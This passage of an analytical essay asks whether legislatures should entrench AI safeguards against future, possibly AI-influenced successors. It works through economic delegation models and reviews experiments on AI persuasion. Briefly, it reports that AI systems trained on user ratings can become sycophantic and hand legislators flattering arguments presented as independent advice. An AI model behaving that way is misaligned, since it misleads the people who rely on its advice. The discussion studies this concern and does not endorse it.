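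The claim that successors will not notice their own corruption is hard to test in its strongest form. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people notice when they lose their jobs or when their votes stop mattering, but that they judge culture by preferences the culture itself has formed. If AI changed a culture for the worse, people would want different things without feeling that they had lost anything. Sahoo's definition of memetic capture includes people's inability to recognise it.

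People's protests against AI's influence on their culture are evidence of harm, but their contentment may be too, since it may show that the capture is complete. Founders who reason this way about a safeguard can treat any wish to repeal it as a symptom of corruption, so no successor could ever show them that the safeguard was a mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some cults and conspiracy theories survive by teaching believers to reinterpret contrary evidence. The belief that AI has corrupted successors can survive in the same way.

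A vote for repeal can still be some evidence of corruption. Suppose that 40 legislatures in 100 are corrupt and that 80 per cent of the corrupt ones would repeal the computation limit. If half of the 60 sound legislatures would also repeal it, because it has become obsolete, then 32 corrupt and 30 sound legislatures vote for repeal, and the vote raises the probability of corruption from 40 to only about 52 per cent. If just one sound legislature in ten would repeal the limit, the probability rises to about 84 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on how often sound successors would want repeal, and that depends on whether the limit still makes sense. Founders who treat the vote as proof of corruption are assuming that it does, which is the question under debate.

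Defenders of binding can reply that a claim may be true even if it is hard to test, and that people do sometimes fail to notice what has changed their wishes. Both points are fair, but neither helps founders tell corruption from learning. Finnveden and colleagues face the same problem with AI systems. One of their warning signs that a system may have drifted from its original values is that it endorses options that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject, but a system that had learned something important would often do this too.

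Sahoo's remedy also depends on the judgment he distrusts. He wants assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to set binding standards for AI's cultural uses. They would first meet before the systems come into use, then again every 18 months. If memetic capture is as hard to notice as he says, the later assemblies could not be relied on to notice it either.

### Founders under the same pressures

Founders may not be sound judges themselves. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and that governments already compete over AI for economic and strategic advantage. They also acknowledge using Claude and ChatGPT to help write and edit their paper. This shows that even people who warn about AI's influence are exposed to it in their own work, though it does not discredit their argument.

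Founders can act selfishly even when AI has no influence on them. Perez (2022), in *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms*, counts AI safety among the problems that need sustained effort from successive governments, and argues that the current generation has an incentive to shift the burden onto later ones. A legislature could do this by limiting training computation to just above what companies can afford today. It would get credit for a safeguard, while its successors would face the industry's opposition once the limit began to constrain companies.

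The usual answer is that corruption is a matter of degree. If AI's influence on politics grows every year, today's legislators are less exposed to it than those of five years from now. *Demonstrating Restraint*, discussing promises between states, adds that good intentions today may not last because both officials and their aims change. But a legislature in 2031 could say the same about its successors in 2036, and each generation could claim to be the last that can judge clearly. Later legislators will also know more, so acting early helps only if judgment worsens faster than knowledge improves.

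If companies influenced the founders, the limit is probably too loose, and requiring a two-thirds vote to change it would help keep it loose. A floor on protection, which successors could raise by an ordinary vote but not lower as easily, would do less damage. Successors could then easily repair a weak rule, but not an excessive one that founders had adopted in a panic.

### Successors with better advisers

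AI may also improve successors' judgment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI's overall effect on reasoning will be good, though it warns of AI systems that could argue skilfully for any falsehood. AI systems could check facts and arguments and point out attempts at manipulation, including by other AI systems. They could make forecasts and build a public record of their accuracy. They could also advise governments on which policies to drop, possibly including a computation limit. Successors with such advisers would have more information than the founders and might reason better about it.

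This depends partly on whether people choose honest advisers. The authors assume that users will prefer truthful and reliable systems, so competition will favour them. Chang, however, writes that systems that learn from users' ratings can become sycophantic, because users often reward agreement more than correction. A legislator who already wanted to lift the limit could then receive a well-written case for doing so and mistake it for independent advice. A record of accurate forecasts would help most with questions that are soon settled, such as whether a new model will pass a safety test next month, and less with whether lifting the limit will lead to a catastrophe in ten years.

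*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers it quite possible that AI able to disrupt public reasoning will arrive before AI that can help govern the disruption. If so, founders have a reason to bind successors in the meantime, but not once good AI advisers are available. Successors may also have less time to think. The same work quotes Robert Kennedy's judgment that the American government would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had only 24 hours to decide. If AI speeds up technology but not legislatures, legislators could have excellent advice and too little time to weigh it.

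Bad influence could also work against repeal. People who know that AI can argue for anything may stop listening to arguments, even sound ones. A legislature might then dismiss the evidence against an obsolete limit as propaganda and keep the limit.

### Signs of corruption that both sides could accept

A useful test of corruption must not depend on whether the safeguard is good. The safeguard's supporters and opponents should be able to agree on the test before the debate begins, and it should apply equally to votes to keep, tighten or repeal the safeguard. Checking for undisclosed payments or falsified safety tests meets this standard, because people can establish whether either occurred without knowing how much computation is dangerous.

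Under Chang's more general test, the people making a change must have the formal authority to make it and be accountable in practice, and there must be no signs of capture. He illustrates the difference between the first two conditions with an employee who discovers that her institution is defrauding the public, which its rules forbid her to report. The institution has the authority to silence her, but that does not make its order legitimate. For a repeal vote, one could ask whether the committee heard the people who would bear the risk, and whether anyone could challenge the decision afterwards. Chang admits that legitimate authority is hard to identify when an institution may already be captured, and that his test does not settle every case.

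Many of the measures that other authors propose track the use of AI, which is not the same as corruption. Kulveit and colleagues would monitor the role AI systems play in forming policy. They would also monitor how complex legislation is, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. Sahoo's cultural index in *Memetic Capture* falls when AI takes over work that people did, such as choosing what others read. A legislature with honest and accurate AI advisers could score badly on such measures while making better decisions than before. Kulveit and colleagues recognise the problem and list how to distinguish helpful support from harmful displacement as an open research question.

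The indicators in Sahoo's paper on policy myopia come closer to measuring judgment. They include how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs and how often officials challenge AI recommendations. Fewer challenges could mean that officials have lost the skill to object or that the recommendations have improved. An auditor could tell which is true by planting errors in some recommendations and counting how many the officials catch. If they catch fewer each year, they are losing the ability to check the advice, whatever they think of the computation limit.

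Manipulation requires a different check. Finnveden and colleagues suggest guarding against drift in AI systems by informing several copies in different ways and having them discuss the right decision. A legislature could similarly give two randomly chosen panels of people the same safety records, but assign one an AI adviser from a company that wants repeal and the other an AI adviser from a body with no stake in the result. If 70 per cent of the first panel and 30 per cent of the second favoured repeal, the choice of adviser would clearly be affecting the result, though the gap would not show which panel was right. Similar results would make it less likely that the company's adviser had swayed the vote, but they could not rule out an influence that had reached everyone beforehand, which is the kind Sahoo fears most.

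A failed test is a reason to hold the vote again under better conditions, but it does not show that the founders were right, because a bribed legislature can still repeal a bad rule. The proof required before a repeal takes effect should also depend on whether a later vote could undo its effects. Chang would require that people be able to roll back any change to an AI system's basic rules. A legislature can restore a reporting duty the following year with little lost, but restoring the computation limit would not recall a dangerous model.

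## Economic models of when to bind and when to leave discretion

An audit may show that successors are corrupt to some degree, but not how much corruption would justify taking a decision away from them. Economists call a similar question the delegation problem. They have studied it since the late 1970s, when Bengt Holmström analysed how much freedom to give someone who is better informed but wants something different. The usual example is a firm's headquarters deciding how far to trust a regional manager who knows the local market but likes to run a large division. Here, founders are in the position of headquarters and successors are in the position of the manager. Founders cannot pay them to decide well, so they can only widen or narrow the successors' range of choices.

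### The delegation model

Suppose a computation limit's permissiveness is measured from 0 to 1, where 0 is the strictest limit that any future conditions could justify and 1 is the loosest. The best limit depends on facts that founders do not have, such as how dangerous large systems turn out to be. Successors will have those facts, but lobbying or impatience makes them want a looser rule than the facts support.

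The best permissiveness is θ (theta), and founders think every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Successors observe θ but prefer θ + *b*, where *b* is their bias. If the rule in force is *a*, the loss is (*a* − θ)². Doubling the error therefore quadruples the loss, and the loss is the same whether a rule is too strict or too loose by a given amount.

With full discretion, successors always choose θ + *b*, so the loss is *b*² whatever the conditions. If founders fix the rule instead, their best choice is the midpoint, 1/2. Their average loss is then the average of (1/2 − θ)² over the whole scale, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Full discretion is better than a fixed rule when *b*² is less than 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29.

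Founders can also set a cap *c* and let successors choose anything up to it. Successors then choose θ + *b* if the cap allows it and *c* if it does not. The loss is *b*² when θ is below *c* − *b*, and (*c* − θ)² when θ is higher. Averaging over all conditions gives:

expected loss = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³] / 3

As the cap *c* rises, this loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. With that cap, the expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. This formula holds for a bias of up to 1/2. If the bias is larger, founders do best to fix the rule at the midpoint.

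Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, derive the same formula and call the result classical. They explain that founders lose at least *b*² if successors always get at least the level of permissiveness they prefer. Founders can lose less only by holding successors below that level in the conditions that call for the most permissiveness, and the best way to do this is with a single ceiling.

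| Bias *b* | Loss under full discretion | Loss under a fixed rule | Loss under the best cap | Level of the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.5 |

A cap on permissiveness is equivalent to a floor under protection. When the bias is 0.1, the cap improves only slightly on full discretion, while a fixed rule produces more than eight times as much loss. At a bias of 0.3, discretion and a fixed rule are almost equally bad, and the cap reduces the loss by more than a third. At a bias of 0.5, successors would choose the cap in every condition, so it works exactly like a fixed rule.

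For any bias between 0 and 1/2, the floor is better than both complete trust and complete binding. Jefferson and the defenders of permanent laws argued mostly about those two extremes. In this model, the amount of corruption determines how high the floor should be, and only extreme corruption justifies leaving successors no choice.

Holmström's result depends on some of his model's simplifications. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show for more general preferences that a single unbroken range of choices is best if the two sides' preferences are similar enough. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, replace the continuous scale of possible conditions with a limited number and find that, at intermediate levels of bias, founders should sometimes give less discretion to successors who are slightly less biased. This matters for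 a legislature that expects only a few possible findings, such as "safe" or "dangerous". As the number of possible conditions grows, the best rule approaches Holmström's.

### Successors of unknown bias

Founders will rarely know *b*, and using its average makes discretion look safer than it is. Suppose successors are equally likely to be sound, with no bias, or corrupt, with a bias of 0.5. Their average bias is 0.25, below the threshold of 0.29, so a founder relying on the average would choose discretion. But the loss under discretion is zero with sound successors and 0.25 with corrupt ones, so the expected loss is 0.125, 50% more than under a fixed rule. The best cap for this mixture is about 0.65, with an expected loss of about 0.054, because it leaves sound successors free in most conditions and still restrains corrupt ones.

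Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, apply the model to constitutions. A median voter writes a constitution for later politicians, who will know more about the state of the world but may be biased in either direction. With defence spending, for example, the voter knows neither how serious future threats will be nor whether the politician will be a hawk or a dove. The best constitution sets a minimum and a maximum and leaves everything in between to the politician. On the scale from 0 to 1, if the bias is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, the limits are 0.1 and 0.9. If it ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, they narrow to 0.2 and 0.8.

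Laussel and Long conclude that, in general, more uncertainty about the world is a reason to give politicians more discretion, while more uncertainty about their bias is a reason to give them less. AI increases both kinds of uncertainty, since founders know little about what the technology will be like in ten years or how it will influence the people who regulate it. Under this model, therefore, great uncertainty alone does not justify strict rules, as is commonly argued, or flexible ones.

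Because this version has both a maximum and a minimum, it also implies that founders should limit how strict successors can be. That makes sense if a frightened legislature might ban harmless systems after an accident. It makes less sense if an overly strict ban is easy to lift later and a permissive rule may do permanent harm, a difference that the squared loss ignores.

### Drift and growing bias

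The basic model has only one decision, whereas founders must consider how long their rule will last. The following illustration uses invented numbers and does not come from the published models. Suppose founders know the best level of permissiveness when they write the rule, so a fixed rule starts with no loss. Each year, conditions move the best level up or down at random, with a variance of σ². After *t* years, the expected loss from the fixed rule is σ²*t*.

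If successors have a constant bias of 0.3, discretion produces a loss of 0.09 every year. With σ = 0.1, the fixed rule produces a loss of 0.01 in its first year, 0.02 in its second and 0.09 in its ninth, so discretion is better after nine years. A founder who wanted to minimize losses would fix the rule for nine years and then give successors discretion. If founders must choose one arrangement for the whole period, they should compare total losses, which are smaller under the fixed rule for periods of up to about 18 years.

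Successors' bias may grow as well. Suppose it starts at zero and rises by 0.02 a year, so that the loss from discretion after t years is (0.02*t)², and conditions drift as before. Discretion is better at first, because successors still have little bias and are already better informed. After 25 years the two losses are equal at 0.25, and from then on the fixed rule is better, although it is badly out of date. If the bias starts at 0.3 and rises at the same rate, discretion is never better.

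An argument for binding must therefore show that corruption will grow fast enough to overtake obsolescence within the period the rule is meant to cover. The loss from obsolescence, modeled as drift, grows in proportion to time, while the loss from corruption, modeled as a steadily rising bias, grows with the square of time. The loss from corruption will eventually be larger, but this may happen later than anyone plans for. The value of σ depends on how fast AI changes, and faster change shortens the useful life of a fixed rule.

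A floor is better than either discretion or a fixed rule here too. In the example with a constant bias of 0.3, discretion and the fixed rule both produce a loss of 0.09 in the ninth year. If the drift is normally distributed, a cap about 0.16 above the original best level would reduce that year's loss to about 0.058. The best cap also rises over time, because founders become less sure where the best level is. They could write this into the rule by lowering the floor under protection on a fixed schedule.

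### When founders cannot say which conditions are likely

The models so far assume that founders can assign probabilities to future conditions. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) point out in *Prior-Free Delegation* that a policymaker with a novel regulatory problem may have no basis for doing so. Their work later became part of a joint paper, *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that founders know the range of possible conditions but nothing about which are likely. Founders then judge each rule by its loss in the worst condition.

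By this standard, the best non-random rule gives successors either full discretion or none. If the bias *b* is at most 1/2, founders can do no better than full discretion, which has a worst-case loss of *b*². If the bias is greater, they should fix the rule at the midpoint, where the worst-case loss is 1/4. Partial discretion does not reduce the worst case because any option that successors would sometimes use is, in some condition, exactly the one they want, and founders then lose the full *b*².

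A floor can still be useful. With a cap at 1 − *b*, the loss never exceeds *b*² and is smaller in many conditions. For a bias below 1/2, founders who add that cap to full discretion therefore keep the same guarantee and give up nothing. He and colleagues show only that the cap cannot improve the guarantee.

The switching point also moves from 0.29 to 1/2. A fixed rule at the midpoint does well on average because extreme conditions are only part of the range, but its worst-case loss is three times its average loss. Founders who have no idea what the future holds should therefore tolerate more bias in their successors before they fix the rule. This is close to Bentham's view that legislators who can only guess at future needs should leave the decision to people who will know those needs.

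Randomizing the limits improves the guarantee. He and colleagues give an example with a bias of 1/2, where both extremes have a worst-case loss of 1/4. With probability 1/3 founders fix the rule at 1/4, and with probability 2/3 they let successors choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The strict rule does well when conditions call for caution, with a loss of at most 1/16 when θ is 1/2 or less, but its loss rises to 9/16 when θ is 1. The permissive range has a loss of 1/4 when θ is 0 and no loss when θ is 1. Because the two options fail in different conditions, the lottery's expected loss is never more than 3/16.

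The best rule of this kind always allows one strict default level and always forbids a range just above it. It allows higher levels only sometimes, with a randomly chosen minimum and maximum. With a bias of 1/2, the default is about 0.41, the forbidden range runs from there to about 0.59, and the worst-case loss falls to about 0.166.

The forbidden range is meant to keep successors at the default when conditions call for strictness. Even in the most dangerous conditions, biased successors would like a slightly looser rule and would choose one if it were allowed. If the only alternative is a large relaxation, they prefer the default until conditions justify a much looser rule. For a computation limit, this would mean refusing a series of modest increases but allowing successors to ask for a substantial one.

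He and colleagues also describe a staged version that would be easier to run. Under the founders' rule, successors first learn the smallest permitted relaxation. They then decide whether to keep the default or apply for a relaxation. If they apply, a lottery determines whether they get it. If they win, they choose freely within the permitted range.

Randomizing helps substantially only when the bias is large. With a bias of 0.3 it reduces the worst-case loss from 0.09 to about 0.081, and with a bias of 0.1 it makes almost no difference. But McGovern and colleagues show that once the bias is 1 or more, so that successors always want more permissiveness than founders could ever accept, a fixed midpoint is best even if founders can use lotteries. A legislature also seems unlikely to accept a safety policy decided by chance. If it could apply again after losing, the lottery would soon stop restraining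 it.

Founders may have partial knowledge of future conditions. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, assumes that they know the average condition but not how conditions vary around it, and finds that a randomly chosen cap gives a better guarantee than any fixed cap. Jia acknowledges that legal limits are rarely set by lottery, but suggests that tiered approvals could serve a similar purpose.

Jia also shows how much the best rule depends on which conditions founders expect. Suppose the best permissiveness is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, and successors have a bias of 0.1. If founders permit only those two levels, successors will choose the right one each time, because the wrong one is much further from what they want. The loss is zero, while the best cap has an expected loss of 0.005. A safeguard with two settings, one for each outcome of a decisive safety test, could work the same way.

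### Impatience and minimum savings

The delegation model treats bias as a fixed shift in what successors want. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) derives a similar result for impatience. A person decides today how much freedom to leave to a later self, who will divide a sum of money between spending and saving. The later self will know whether something like an illness has made spending urgent, and how urgent it is, but will also be tempted to spend too much. Nobody else can check the urgency.

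The person should fix the whole plan in advance if no new information will arrive, and should leave the later self complete freedom if there is no temptation. When there is both new information and temptation, Amador and colleagues prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, provided there is an upper limit on how urgent spending can be. The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger.

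Suppose the later self gives future benefits only 80 per cent of their proper weight, so every present need looks 1.25 times as urgent as it is. If the greatest possible urgency is 2, a later self whose true urgency is 1.7 will spend as though it were more than 2. No true level of urgency could justify that much spending, so the person making the plan gains nothing by allowing it. The best savings minimum rules out this spending and also restrains a few later selves whose spending a real need could have explained.

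A legislature that expects its successors to be impatient could let them choose how long each safety review lasts but forbid any review shorter than six months. The successors could then adjust the length to suit most differences between systems, but they could not waive the review.

A minimum alone is the best arrangement only if, roughly, the probability of a given level of urgency does not fall too steeply as urgency rises. Many common distributions meet this condition, and nearly all do when temptation is weak. When the condition fails, the person can do better by also removing some choices in the middle of the range, much as the rule from He and colleagues does.

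The assumption that urgency has an upper limit also matters. Amador and colleagues note that if urgency has no limit, and extremely urgent cases are common enough, complete freedom can be best even for a tempted person. Someone could therefore argue that a future legislature facing a pandemic might need an AI system so badly that no minimum review would make sense. An emergency exception would answer this argument only if successors could not declare an emergency whenever they liked.

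Discretion is unnecessary if outsiders can verify how urgent a case is. Amador and colleagues point out that the person could then write a plan that depends directly on the facts, and temptation would have no effect. For AI, this favours rules based on results that an independent laboratory can confirm. Discretion is still necessary for questions that no test settles, such as whether a new system's benefits justify its risks.

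They also extend the analysis to constitutions. A government learns how valuable public services are, but values its own spending more than the citizens do. The minimum savings requirement then becomes a limit on public spending. The citizens take the place of the earlier self. Because they and the government are different people, the mathematics does not depend on the doubtful idea that a nation is one person binding himself.

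### Manipulated evidence

All these models assume that successors know the true conditions. Impatience and capture fit this assumption reasonably well, but manipulation does not, because it changes what successors believe as well as what they want.

Manipulation that always makes conditions look safer by the same amount has the same effect as a larger bias. Unpredictable errors add to the loss. When successors take their information at face value, the expected loss from discretion is *b*² plus the variance of the errors. With a bias of 0.2 and accurate information, the loss is 0.04, and discretion is clearly better than a fixed rule. If their information is also typically wrong by 0.25 in either direction, the loss rises to about 0.10 and the fixed rule becomes better.

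A floor protects less well against complete deception. Suppose successors have a bias of 0.3 and founders have capped permissiveness at 0.7, the best cap if successors see the true conditions. A company then falsifies every safety test, so conditions always seem to justify the greatest permissiveness. Successors always choose 0.7, and the expected loss is 0.123, compared with 0.083 for a rule fixed at the midpoint. If founders expected such deception half the time, they should lower the cap to about 0.55, just above the midpoint.

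Besides restricting successors, founders can protect the evidence that successors will rely on, for example by entrenching the independence of the laboratories that run safety tests or the public's right to see the results. If this works, successors keep their discretion and use it better, whereas a floor does not improve their information. But protecting evidence will not help against legislators who have accurate reports and ignore them.

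### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Squared loss penalizes a rule that is too strict as much as one that is equally too loose. With AI, a rule that is too loose may allow the release of a dangerous model that nobody can recall. If an error toward permissiveness is nine times as bad as an equal error toward strictness, the best fixed rule moves from 0.5 to 0.25, and the bias at which it becomes better than discretion falls from 0.29 to about 0.14. If permissive errors are 100 times as bad, that threshold falls to about 0.05. Founders who accept the same estimate of corruption can therefore disagree about whether to bind their successors because they differ on how bad the worst outcome would be.

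Even this change leaves out the effect of irreversibility on learning. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. The relevant kind here is quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as what a decision-maker gains from new information by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the decision-maker may learn more in the meantime.

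Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, illustrate the idea with polluted lakes. When nutrients from sewage build up, algae spread and trout decline. If an authority controls the pollution now and finds that the lake was never in danger, it can allow pollution again. If it waits and the trout disappear, reducing the pollution later may not bring them back, because another species can take their place. The same asymmetry applies to values, since future generations may turn out to care about the lake more than the present one does.

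Applied to AI, this argument supports keeping the computation limit in force while people learn, but it also counts against making the limit permanent. The option is worth something only if somebody can later act on what people have learned. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish a plan that uses new information at each step from one that settles every later decision at the start. An irrevocable safeguard is a plan of the second kind, so it loses the value of everything successors discover.

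An invented example shows how corruption affects this value. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that systems above the limit are catastrophically dangerous. Lifting the limit now brings a gain of 10 if they are safe and a loss of 100 if they are dangerous, so the expected result is −1. Keeping the limit for ever gives 0. If founders keep it for two years while conclusive tests are run, the possible gain falls to 8, but successors can avoid the loss by lifting the limit only if the systems prove safe. The expected result is then 7.2.

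That calculation assumes successors obey the test. If they might lift the limit even after a failed test, a permanent ban is better once the probability that they would do so exceeds 72 per cent. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold falls to just over 7 per cent. The value of successors' knowledge is the same in both cases, and only the harm they could do by ignoring it changes. This is the economic models' strongest support for binding successors who are mostly trustworthy. A rule that let successors lift the limit only after an independent laboratory had confirmed a pass would keep the 7.2 without relying on their restraint.

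The example also assumes that two years of waiting will settle the question. Fisher and Hanemann point out in an earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), that the original argument for postponing irreversible steps assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone took them. That assumption may be false for AI. If researchers can discover the dangers of large systems only by building some, a complete ban prevents the learning that was supposed to justify it. Small, closely supervised exceptions would preserve more of the option value, provided they could not themselves cause the catastrophe.

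Whether to act now or wait also depends on the speed of learning. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate exercise in which waiting to cut emissions can be best when knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly. Acting early is better when knowledge improves slowly and the climate may soon reach a tipping point. Similarly, legislators deciding whether to adopt an AI safeguard can reasonably wait for better evidence only if it is likely to arrive before the harm.

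Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the adoption of technologies such as generative AI when society learns about their risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason for slower adoption. Their result suggests a limit that loosens in steps as evidence accumulates.

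Strict safeguards can also do irreversible harm. Patients may die while a safeguard delays a useful medical system, and a country that falls behind a military rival because of a safeguard may not catch up after the legislature lifts it. Option value therefore favours a strict safeguard only if the harm it prevents is harder to undo, or much larger, than the harm it causes.

### Estimating the bias

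Founders need an estimate of *b*, the successors' bias, before they can use any of these formulas. Successors' choices alone do not reveal it. If successors set permissiveness at 0.8, they may be unbiased and responding to conditions that called for 0.8, or they may have a bias of 0.3 and be responding to conditions that called for 0.5. Experiments on AI persuasion measure how far opinions move, but a change in opinion does not convert directly into a point on a scale of safeguards. Founders who want their rule to last also have a motive to overestimate how corrupt their successors will be.

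The worst-case approach only partly resolves this difficulty. He and colleagues show that founders need only an upper bound on the bias, because the rule designed for the largest possible bias also gives the best guarantee when the actual bias may be smaller. But they still assume that successors never want a stricter rule than founders would. And founders who cannot rule out extreme corruption will choose a bound so high that the rule leaves almost no discretion.

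A cap works fairly well even when founders misestimate the bias. If they believe the bias is 0.3 when it is really 0.1, they set the cap at 0.7 and the expected loss is about 0.015, compared with 0.010 under full discretion and 0.083 under a fixed rule. If they believe it is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, they set the cap at 0.9 and the expected loss is about 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the best possible cap and 0.090 under full discretion.

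Founders could also tie the floor to later evidence of corruption. In one version of Jain and Roy's model, headquarters commits to a series of caps and chooses among them using a public report on the expected conflict of interest. The cap falls as the conflict grows, and the manager has no discretion once the conflict reaches 1/2. An AI safeguard could similarly become harder to loosen after auditors found falsified tests or undisclosed payments. Founders would then need to estimate less in advance, but the auditors would become an obvious target for anyone who wanted a looser rule.

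## Experiments on AI persuasion, impatience and self-binding

No experiment provides the figure for successors' bias that the economic models need. But experiments can test two premises of the case for binding: that AI will change what successors believe, and that successors will not notice. Large persuasion experiments have tested both since 2025. An older line of experiments studies people who can take a benefit now or leave something for later, and some also test whether binding helps. Nearly all the participants came from the general public, so they resemble voters in a referendum on a safeguard more than they resemble legislators.

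### Persuasion by AI and by human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

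The human experts had several advantages. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
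|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent in the human groups.

The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. First they coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching raised the debaters' effect by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. Measured within each study, AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. (The 4.6 in the table pools AI's results from three studies.)

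The researchers then held the AI to human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

This suggests that AI's advantage lies in how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without restrictions and about 12 with them. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two studies, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

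That last result supports the premise that successors may not notice when someone misleads them. However, the experiments measured persuasion, and not all persuasion is manipulation. Some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate, so some participants probably changed their minds because they had learned something. The experiments do show that people who cannot tell true claims from false ones depend on the honesty of whoever runs the system.

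A legislature could imitate the speed restriction by limiting the length of submissions and spacing them out. It could do so without first agreeing on whether the computation limit is good, but members would also receive less true information.

Each participant heard only one side. In a debate over repeal, supporters of the safeguard would respond, perhaps with AI systems of their own. The two effects might cancel out, or the side with better evidence might win, but we can't learn which from an experiment with a single persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access might not make the contest fair, since the companies that build the systems can decide which positions the systems will argue for. The companies have an obvious reason to use that power when the debate is about a limit on them.

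Interested parties already use campaign advertising to change opinion, so it is also a useful comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants. On letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while a real campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, with an older AI system, had found no clear difference between AI and human messages. Longer exposure may explain part of the new gap, since the video lasted at most a minute and the typical conversation had seven turns.

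### Opinions and actions

A change of opinion affects a safeguard only if people act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could get people to act, using eight real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants talked to an AI system for about seven minutes and could then go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Compared with a control group, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

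The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI system and instructions in the first study. It was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at producing signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

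The likely reason is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. A company that wanted to end a computation limit could therefore affect the outcome just by getting people who already favour repeal to write to their representatives. Opinion surveys before and after such a campaign might show no change. Mobilising people is not in itself manipulation, and supporters of the limit could do the same.

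The results for donations were similar in the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Participants risked little by signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus. A legislator who votes to repeal a safeguard does so in public and may have to answer to a party and to voters, so these results may not apply to such votes. The researchers also paid participants, which secured attention that a campaign would struggle to get. Both teams acknowledge that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

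### How long the effects last

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported an earlier set of British experiments in which between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect on opinions remained after one month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer before asking their participants the same questions again, in September 2026. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three studies replied. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

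This is evidence for a waiting period. If repeal required two votes ten months apart, a single burst of persuasion before the first vote would have lost about 85 per cent of its effect on opinion by the second. But people may forget sound arguments as readily as false ones, so successors could also lose some of what they had correctly learned during the delay. Campaigners who knew the timetable could also start again before the second vote.

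It remains unclear whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen a persuasive effect, and the answer matters more the more often people consult chatbots. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help answer this. Each of 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with the same AI system about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation, and reported after each one how much their opinion had changed. Because every participant talked to an AI system, the study has no untreated comparison group, and the last measurement came immediately after the fourth conversation.

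### Comparison with organised deliberation

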